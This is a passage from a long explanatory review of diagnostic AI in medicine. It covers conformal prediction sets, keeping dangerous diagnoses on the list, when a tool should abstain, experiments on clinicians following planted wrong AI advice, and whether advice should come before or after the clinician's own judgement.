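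A prediction set varies in length. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model that gives each diagnosis a score. To build a list that contains the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, a hospital could follow these steps:

1. Collect 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records were not used to train the tool.
2. Run the tool on each patient and note the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
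3. Subtract that probability from 1. A patient whose true diagnosis got 80% scores 0.20, and one whose true diagnosis got 5% scores 0.95. High scores mean that the tool did badly.
4. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.93.
5. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that scores 0.93 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of 7% or more.

The method works because a new patient who resembles the 99 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The true diagnosis scores at or below the cut-off in at least 90 of the 100 possible positions. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are not calibrated, but poor probabilities make the cut-off more lenient and the lists longer.

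The same method can set a fixed length. The hospital would score each past case by the position of the true diagnosis on the tool's list and take the 90th smallest score. If that were 6, the tool would show six diagnoses in every case. Both rules give about 90% coverage, but only the first shortens the list when the diagnosis is clear.

A prediction set can include the right diagnosis even when the top-ranked one is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set contained the correct category in 79.7% of the cases where the top answer was wrong and omitted it in the other 20.3%.

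Coverage doesn't measure whether the other entries on the list are sensible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares prediction sets for cervical cell samples with the categories that several experts chose for the same samples. The sets reliably contained the true category but often also included unlikely ones.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many similar patients and over the possible choices of past cases. "Similar" means the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99 past cases. That assumption fails if the tool moves to a different hospital or an epidemic changes which diseases are common.

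Even at the same hospital, the guarantee does not apply separately to each group of patients. If 900 of 1,000 patients are adults and 100 are children, lists that contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the adults and only 45% of the children still reach 90% overall. A hospital can calibrate separately for each group if it has enough past cases from each.

The 90% guarantee applies to the average across patients, so a particular patient's list may have a higher or lower chance of including the correct diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The length of a list does vary from patient to patient, but the guarantee is not specific to each patient. For the same reason, a tool that recommends a diagnosis whenever its list has one entry may be right more or less than 90% of the time, so the builder has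 to measure the accuracy of those recommendations separately.

Hospitals also calibrate a tool once and then use it for months, while the guarantee is an average over many possible calibrations. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, used images of colon tissue to test how much this matters. They calibrated the same model many times with different small samples, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 cases per sample, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, the problem disappeared. For the 99 cases in the example above, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%.

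With enough data from similar patients, conformal prediction keeps errors close to the chosen rate. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction*, a study of multiple sclerosis, calibrated its model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. On new data, the share of sets that omitted the correct answer closely matched the rate the researchers had chosen. As they required greater certainty, more patients got sets with more than one entry.

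### Keeping must-not-miss diagnoses on the list

Before the scan, the 7% rule would list all three of the chest-pain patient's possible diagnoses. After the scan, it would still list embolism (88%) and muscular pain (10%) but drop aortic dissection (2%). The rule is based only on probability, so it doesn't account for a torn aorta being far more dangerous than a pulled muscle.

Higher overall coverage wouldn't necessarily stop a tool from missing a rare diagnosis. If one in 200 patients with chest pain has a dissection, a tool could leave dissection off every list and lose only half a percentage point of coverage.

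A separate rule for must-not-miss diagnoses is more direct. Clinicians write down the dangerous diseases for each complaint, and the tool lists any of them with a probability of at least, say, 1%. Dissection, at 2%, then returns to the list. If the probabilities are calibrated, one in 50 patients with that entry has the disease, and the other 49 get an entry they don't need. Each disease the clinicians add can also lengthen the tool's list. If there were ten such diseases, and each fell between 1% and 7% for a fifth of patients, the average list would grow by two entries.

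The hospital can also set the cut-off from its own patients with the disease. For example, it could score 99 past patients with dissection as before, but use the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.985, the tool should list dissection whenever its probability is at least 1.5%. About 95% of similar patients with a dissection would then have it on their list. Finding enough cases is difficult. A hospital needs at least 19 confirmed dissections to aim for 95%, and with so few, the actual coverage could be well off the target.

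A system can also take into account what the doctor will do with the list. Li and Yu built a system that returns a prediction set and an action, and penalised sets that would lead to a harmful action when severe disease was likely. On chest X-rays, the share of patients with abnormal lungs for whom the system chose no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. On skin images, the share of patients with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma whom it sent to routine follow-up fell from 1.84% to 0.66%.

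Both gains came with longer lists, which averaged 1.7 of four possible categories for the X-rays and 6.2 of eight for the skin images. A list of six of eight skin diseases gives a doctor very little information, although the recommended action may still be useful. The X-ray result also depended on the penalties the researchers had assigned. When they halved the penalty for harmful actions, the error rate rose to about 3%.

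Rare diseases remain a problem for any such rule. The system made no errors on the 42 squamous cell carcinomas in the skin data used to check safety. After correcting for the number of claims they tested, Li and Yu still could not rule out an error rate of 21.6%, so their method could not establish that the rate for this cancer was below 5%. Even without that correction, 42 cases with no errors can rule out only rates above about 7%.

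### How people use prediction sets

Doctors may do better with a set of possible answers than with a single one. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) divided 62 cardiologists into two groups. One group saw a single suggested interpretation of each heart tracing and the other saw a set. Seeing a set significantly improved accuracy, particularly for complex tracings and for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. The differences were about 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium. Explanations in words improved accuracy further.

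This was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which researchers stage the advice instead of running a finished AI system, so it shows that a well-chosen set of diagnoses can help cardiologists, but not that a real model's sets would. The result also differs from the radiology experiment with GPT-4, where a list of five helped least. Heart tracings may be more like the skin lesions in the seven-category test, which have fewer possible diagnoses for a short set to miss.

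Larger experiments have used everyday tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial comparing conformal sets with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, which supports letting the length of the list vary with the difficulty of the case.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez ran a study with 2,751 people. Those who had to choose an answer from the prediction set did better than those who could also choose an answer outside it. A clinical tool shouldn't copy that restriction, because a doctor limited to the chest-pain patient's two-item list after the scan could not diagnose a dissection.

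Prediction sets also leave out information that doctors need. The list "embolism, muscular pain" looks the same whether the probabilities are 88% and 10% or 50% and 48%. Hullman and colleagues point out that users can apply a calibrated probability directly to a treatment decision, while with a set they must work out how to choose among its entries. A tool can avoid this problem by listing the diagnoses in the set with their probabilities.

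### Scoring the list and the final diagnosis separately

Testers often report only whether a model's final diagnosis is right. Arya Rao's study showed that a high score on this measure is poor evidence of how well the model lists possible diagnoses.

In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) separately report the accuracy of a small language model's ranking of diagnoses and its probabilities. The model runs offline on laptops in East African clinics. The correct diagnosis came first in eight of ten test cases and among the first three in all ten. The probabilities were much less reliable, differing from the model's observed accuracy by an average of 27.5 percentage points (the expected calibration error). A clinic could reasonably show this model's first three diagnoses and hide the percentages.

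Ten cases are far too few to settle this, and they came from the same templates as much of the training data. The true rate for the first three entries could be as low as 72%. A fuller evaluation would report, at every stage of the work-up, how often the list contains the correct diagnosis, how long it is and how often it includes each must-not-miss disease.

### When to give no diagnosis

Sometimes a tool should neither recommend a diagnosis nor list several, and should ask for more information instead. Whether to do so depends on the costs. If a wrong diagnosis costs W, asking for more information or passing the case to a specialist costs A, and the leading diagnosis has probability p, then committing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. The tool should commit only when

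p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong diagnosis would be ten times as bad as doing another test, the tool should recommend a single diagnosis only when that diagnosis is more than 90% likely. The threshold falls to 50% if a wrong diagnosis would be only twice as bad.

The formula also shows why a builder must assign a penalty to referrals. When A is zero, the tool should commit only when it is certain. Similarly, when Li and Yu added a referral option to their X-ray system, it referred every patient at the lowest penalty they tried. A hospital should therefore look at the share of cases a tool passes on as well as its accuracy on the rest. Decision2Care, for example, was nearly always right about the cases it kept, but it passed on about half.

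Prediction sets can also show when a tool has too little information. Under the 7% rule, a list can have up to 14 entries, and one that long suggests that the findings fit many diseases. The list can also be empty, for example if 20 diseases each have a probability of 5%. A doctor could take an empty list to mean that nothing is wrong, so the screen should show a message that the tool couldn't reach a conclusion.

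The request for data should be specific. In one breast cancer case in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, the prediction set contained three subtypes, mainly because the status of the protein HER2 was uncertain. Further laboratory tests for HER2 could resolve this uncertainty before the doctors chose a treatment. The lung cancer study *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* similarly interprets an ambiguous set as a reason for closer monitoring or more tests, not for changing the treatment.

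During a conversation, a single question may supply the missing information. Ren and colleagues describe a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A model with unreliable confidence immediately diagnoses appendicitis and recommends surgery, then changes its answer to a urinary infection when the patient mentions watery diarrhoea. A better model asks about diarrhoea first and then whether anyone else is ill. It diagnoses gastroenteritis only after learning that two family members fell ill after the same lunch.

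Some refusals shouldn't depend on the model's confidence. Aletheia's developers wanted it never to answer questions about drug doses, because a wrong number could kill a patient. They put the rule in ordinary software that checks each request before it reaches the language model. In a test of 21 requests, the software blocked all nine that it should have and let the other 12 through. Similar software could stop a tool from naming a diagnosis until someone has entered the result of a decisive test, such as lipase for suspected pancreatitis.

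## Why clinicians accept wrong advice and what reduces it

Even a well-calibrated tool will sometimes recommend the wrong diagnosis, and the clinician then has to notice. Researchers plant errors in the advice to test how often clinicians notice them. In most of these experiments, clinicians adopt many of the errors, even when they have training or long experience. Clinicians also override correct advice, which can harm patients just as much.

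### Planted errors in written cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendations alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

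Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then graded the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

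These averages seem to cover all six cases, and in three of them both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors in the other three lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the first-choice diagnosis score by about 37. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

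Qazi's trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, reported that physicians with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The cases may have been different, so the two trials can't be compared directly. But Qazi's physicians could still have done better overall with AI than without it, even if they did worse on the three cases with errors.

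*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline. Its 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model, one that repeats the same kind of mistake. About half of the clinicians saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

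| Type of prediction | Change from the 73.0% baseline, without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. On these figures, the AI would improve accuracy on average only if fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased, or about 33% with explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. They therefore had little reason to look for a pattern in the mistakes.

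### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

Doctors find out what happens to many of their patients, and might learn from this when to distrust a tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 doctors in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

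| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "high" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

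In the first experiment, the average doctor treated ten fewer patients in the group of 30 labelled "low" than in the group of 30 labelled "high", which would mean about five fewer recoveries. These choices also made the labels look accurate, because at the average treatment rates about 65% of the "high" patients would recover but only 48% of the "low" ones. A doctor could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

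In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the doctors thought it worked. On average, they left only six or seven of the "high" patients untreated, so they saw few of them recover without the drug. In both experiments, the rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage who recovered with the drug. This suggests that the doctors mostly counted recoveries after treatment and gave little weight to recoveries without it.

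The problem isn't specific to AI. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told the labels came from an AI. The doctors' opinions of AI also did not predict how closely they followed the labels.

The doctors may have been sensible to follow the labels at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them the AI was untested. But this is a weaker excuse for their ratings of the drug, because they gave those after seeing all 60 outcomes.

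### How much experience protects

Several imaging studies compare clinicians at different levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

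AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in Milan by Filippo Pesapane's team, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

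| Study and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions | 79.7% and 19.8% | 82.3% and 45.5% |
| Pesapane's team: wrong suggestions followed | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Aneurysm study: scans rated normal, without AI and with a false alarm | 63.3% and 23.3% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

Experienced readers did better in all three studies, but they were unaffected only in the aneurysm study, and that result comes from just 30 pairs of readings. The wrong advice may not explain all of the drop in the Dratsch experiment. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

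Language models seem to cause a similar problem. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for breast lesions in 84.0% of assessments when the model's risk estimate was right, and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Junior residents accounted for most of the decline.

A tool can also cause omission errors, in which clinicians miss something because the tool didn't mark it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

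The same readers were not misled by the AI's false alarms. Among 14 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers may have felt able to dismiss a marked area when they saw that it had a low suspicion score. Or they may have recalled fewer women in the second round, with or without cancer, which would both lower detection and raise correct clearances. Eye tracking gives some evidence that they searched less carefully, since they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47).

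### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is that language models write so fluently that a wrong answer sounds as assured as a right one. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about confident mistakes. One surgeon said that you can often hear when a junior doctor is unsure, but an AI may give a wrong answer with confidence, and a junior may not dare to question it. Fluency is a plausible cause, but a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no study that had tested it directly. It can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists also follow wrong advice that consists of a single number or the word "normal".

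Workload is another likely cause, since accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which electrocardiogram machines wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An editorial on the Jabbour study suggests that time pressure makes such errors worse. But the physicians in Qazi's study had over 12 minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice, so more time alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

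Doctors may also accept wrong advice because they assume that the vendor and the hospital have checked the tool, while the vendor and the hospital count on doctors to catch its mistakes. Vinas and colleagues think their participants probably assumed that someone had validated the AI.

Fear of blame can have a similar effect. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists used 90 chest X-rays to judge whether patients needed a CT scan. They read the X-rays without AI, then in three sessions with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. They followed 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they thought its result would stay in the patient's file, and 80.5% when they thought the researchers would delete it. The difference was statistically significant but small, about two of 40 readings. Bernstein and colleagues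 suggest that disagreeing feels riskier when there is a record of it.

The effort of checking may explain more of the results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A mark on a mammogram shows the reader where to look, so checking it can be quick. If there is no mark, the reader can check the AI only by searching the whole image, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. This explanation fits the British readers' results better than a general tendency to agree with AI does.

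When an AI recommends a single diagnosis, such as appendicitis, a doctor can quickly check that the patient's findings fit it, but has to repeat much of the diagnostic work to check that nothing else fits better.

A doctor may change a diagnosis after seeing the AI's without deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When residents kept their rating and only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

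### When clinicians reject correct advice

Rejecting correct advice can do just as much harm as accepting wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Response to the AI's diagnosis | Number | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong |
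|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 395 | 379 | 16 |
| Rejected it | 104 | 33 | 71 |

When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they therefore ended up with far more wrong diagnoses after rejecting its advice than after accepting it. The AI may have been wrong too in some of the 71 cases. But its advice was usually right when clinicians accepted it, so they probably rejected correct advice in many of the 71.

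Experience may make this error more likely. Professors of otology (ear medicine) accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents. The professors rejected it 26 times, and 15 of those cases ended in a wrong diagnosis.

Doctors can get little benefit from a model that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* review gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored significantly higher than the physicians who used it. They may have rejected its correct diagnoses, or they may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. Teaching doctors to use a model may not close this gap, since the model alone also scored 11.5 points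 higher than the trained physicians in Pakistan.

A hospital that tries only to stop clinicians from following wrong advice can lose much of a tool's benefit. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. In one set of cases, correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. In another set, wrong advice lowered it by 24 points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

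If such a tool were right 90% of the time, it would improve accuracy by about 9.5 points on average. A stern warning that halved doctors' response to all of its advice would halve the harm from wrong advice, but it would also cut the overall gain to less than five points. To be worthwhile, a remedy has to help doctors reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice.

### Which remedies work

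There is little evidence that short training or instructions help. The 20-hour course did not prevent the errors in Qazi's trial, although it may have made them less common, which can't be determined without an untrained group. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial did not significantly affect how radiologists changed their assessments of lung nodules. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, trying to shift radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms made no significant difference either.

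Explanations have had mixed results. Pesapane's team found the largest benefit. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed 36.1% of its wrong ratings without an explanation and 17.8% with a heat map. But only six radiologists took part, and the heat maps came in the last session, after they had read the same mammograms twice. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review that describes this study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

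An explanation is most likely to help when it makes the advice easier to check. Bernstein and colleagues found that drawing a box around each suspicious area reduced the share of cancers radiologists missed from 33.0% to 20.7% in cases the AI had wrongly labeled "normal". Those X-rays had no boxes, but the researchers think the boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. The result again rests on very few readings, and the session with boxes always came last.

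Accountability could help or hurt, depending on which decisions doctors have to explain. Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But if a hospital asks for an explanation only when a doctor overrides the AI, agreeing becomes the safer choice for the doctor. It would be fairer to review a sample of both agreements and disagreements against the patient's final diagnosis, though none of these experiments tested such a policy.

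Asking the AI to criticise the clinician's plan is promising in theory, because the clinician has to form a plan before the AI looks for findings that don't fit it. Some trainees in general practice in Germany already work this way, according to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. One trainee described using a model to find diagnoses they had not thought of: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

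The trial closest to this idea is *From Tool to Teammate*, in which clinicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. It measured how well they answered structured questions about the cases, which doesn't show whether they could reject a wrong criticism. If doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from a model, they might presumably also abandon a correct one when the model criticizes it, so researchers should test this remedy with planted errors too.

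*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with planted errors, provides the most direct evidence that a remedy can work. Accuracy ratings in traffic-light colours raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

### How to measure reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A single accuracy figure can't measure this, because clinicians who follow all the advice will score well if the tool is usually right. A hospital can measure it better by planting wrong advice in cases with known diagnoses and reporting separately how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice. It also needs clinicians to diagnose the same cases without AI for comparison.

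Bernstein's results show why the cases without AI matter. These figures are from the session in which the radiologists saw no boxes and thought the AI's results would stay on file.

| What the AI wrongly said | Radiologists wrong with AI | Radiologists wrong without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 33.0% | 2.7% | 30.3 points |
| "Abnormal" | 86.0% | 51.4% | 34.6 points |

False alarms and false reassurance had similar effects on the radiologists' decisions. False alarms seem far more persuasive in the first column of percentages, but the radiologists would have ordered unnecessary scans for about half of the false-alarm patients anyway. Subtracting the decisions they would have made without the tool gives the effect of its advice, which for correct advice is the improvement due to the tool.

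If clinicians also record a diagnosis before they see the advice, the hospital can compare it with the advice and the final diagnosis. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* proposes sorting cases into eight categories, according to whether the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis were each right or wrong.

| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Good outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
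| Right | Right | Keeps the diagnosis | Abandons a correct diagnosis |
| Right | Wrong | Overrides the AI | Switches to a wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the correct diagnosis | Wrongly rejects the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Finds the correct diagnosis independently | Stays wrong |

The error in the first row occurred in 3.9% of cases in the reply's own data. In the ear study, clinicians abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, and the AI had agreed with 33 of them. The reply suggests that unrealistic explanations might be a cause.

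The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones in kind and, if possible, in frequency. In Qazi's trial, half of the advice given to one group was wrong, and in the main part of the Dratsch experiment, 30% was wrong. Participants who see this many errors may become suspicious and check the advice more than users of a tool that is rarely wrong. Using the AI's real mistakes, as Taib and colleagues did, makes the errors more realistic. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of their six radiologists, who had partly seen through the cover story.

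Simulations can measure what doctors do as well as what they write. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They received AI advice that was sometimes unsafe.

A small test can easily mislead. If 20 clinicians each see five planted errors and follow 30% of them overall, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%, and wider if some clinicians trust the advice much more than others. A hospital comparing two displays with a test that size could detect a halving of commission errors but would probably miss a smaller improvement.

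## Showing the output before or after the clinician's own judgement

A tool can show its output as soon as the doctor opens the case, or only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Suppose a man with chest pain has a torn aorta and the tool wrongly favours a heart attack. A doctor who reads that first may anchor on it and never ask the man whether the pain spread to his back. If the tool shows its output later, the doctor reasons without its influence, but may already have settled on a heart attack and pay little attention to a list that includes the tear.

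Trials have found only small differences in accuracy between showing the output before the clinician's own judgement and showing it after. With language models, it may matter more whether the model is given the clinician's opinion before it answers.

### Suggestions before the first question

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that a tool should make its suggestions at the start, before the doctor's first hypothesis determines which findings they look for and enter. Many doctors also never ask a tool for advice. In an earlier trial of Isabel in children's clinics, junior doctors looked at its advice only about 2% of the time.

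Kostopoulou and colleagues tested early suggestions with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, asking for whatever information they wanted. One group saw no list. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. The late group entered a diagnosis first, then saw the diagnoses that the answers to their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more or change their diagnosis.

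| When the GP saw a list | Correct diagnoses | Odds ratio compared with no list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63% | |
| Before asking questions | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| After entering a diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, with no detectable increase in the number of questions or the time taken. The four-point difference between the early-list and late-list groups could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that early lists are better.

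The lists were also better than a real tool's would be, because they always included the correct diagnosis and two GPs had checked them. The screen showed each list for at least 20 seconds, so it was hard to ignore. The diagnoses appeared in random order, so the order gave the GPs no reason to anchor on any one of them. A ranked list or a single answer might have had a different effect.

A replication in Greece, *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, also found that doctors who saw suggestions early were more accurate than those who worked unaided. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) then tested an early list built into patient record software, with 34 London GPs seeing actors as patients in simulated consultations. The list appeared as soon as the GP typed the reason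 for the visit. With the list, diagnostic accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and the share of patients GPs managed appropriately rose from 59.3% to 66.2%.

The GPs always used the tool in their second session, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although they did not clearly improve from patient to patient within a session. The tool also changed how they kept records. They coded about 12 symptoms and signs per patient during the consultation when they used it, compared with fewer than two before. Nearly three-quarters of them had previously written their notes only at the end of the consultation, when a doctor may mainly remember the findings that fit the diagnosis.

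Late advice did better in a Canadian experiment with Isabel, although the researchers had expected early use to help most. For *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) recruited 190 medical students, residents and practising doctors. According to *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the study's entry in the ISRCTN public register, each participant was to solve 16 cases. Half would get Isabel after reading only the patient's main complaint, and half after reading everything. Sibbald and colleagues found that Isabel led participants to consider more diagnoses, and made a correct diagnosis more likely, whether they used it early or late.

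The contrast with the English trial may come from how the participants got their information. The Canadian late group read a complete case, so an early hunch could not stop them from collecting an important finding. The English GPs had to ask for each finding, as doctors do with real patients.

An older Isabel study, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, also suggests that advice given after doctors have made their own decisions can add to their list of diagnoses. Participants consulted Isabel only after deciding for themselves. They then added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case attempts, and never removed one. But in 44 attempts they dropped important tests they had planned.

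None of these studies involved real patients. DDX-BRO did, and its early use of Isabel made no measurable difference to diagnostic quality.

### Asking the doctor first

The most direct comparison of the two orders with a language model comes from Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to one of two workflows with their collaborative version of GPT-4:

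- **AI first:** The doctor pasted in the case and saw the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering.
- **AI second:** The doctor answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and the answers into the model, read its response and then kept or revised the answers.

In both workflows, the model could also produce a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the model or both, with brief evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with the model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders scored the answers on the differential, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

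| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the workflows was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first doctors scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The model was usually right, so this result doesn't show that they avoided anchoring. A trial with planted errors could give the opposite result.

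The 75% baseline is the AI-second doctors' own score before they consulted the model, not a separate group's score, so some of their seven-point gain may come from looking at the case again. After consulting the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared similar workflows in China, using 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. The system, PULSE, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's output and revised their answers. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start.

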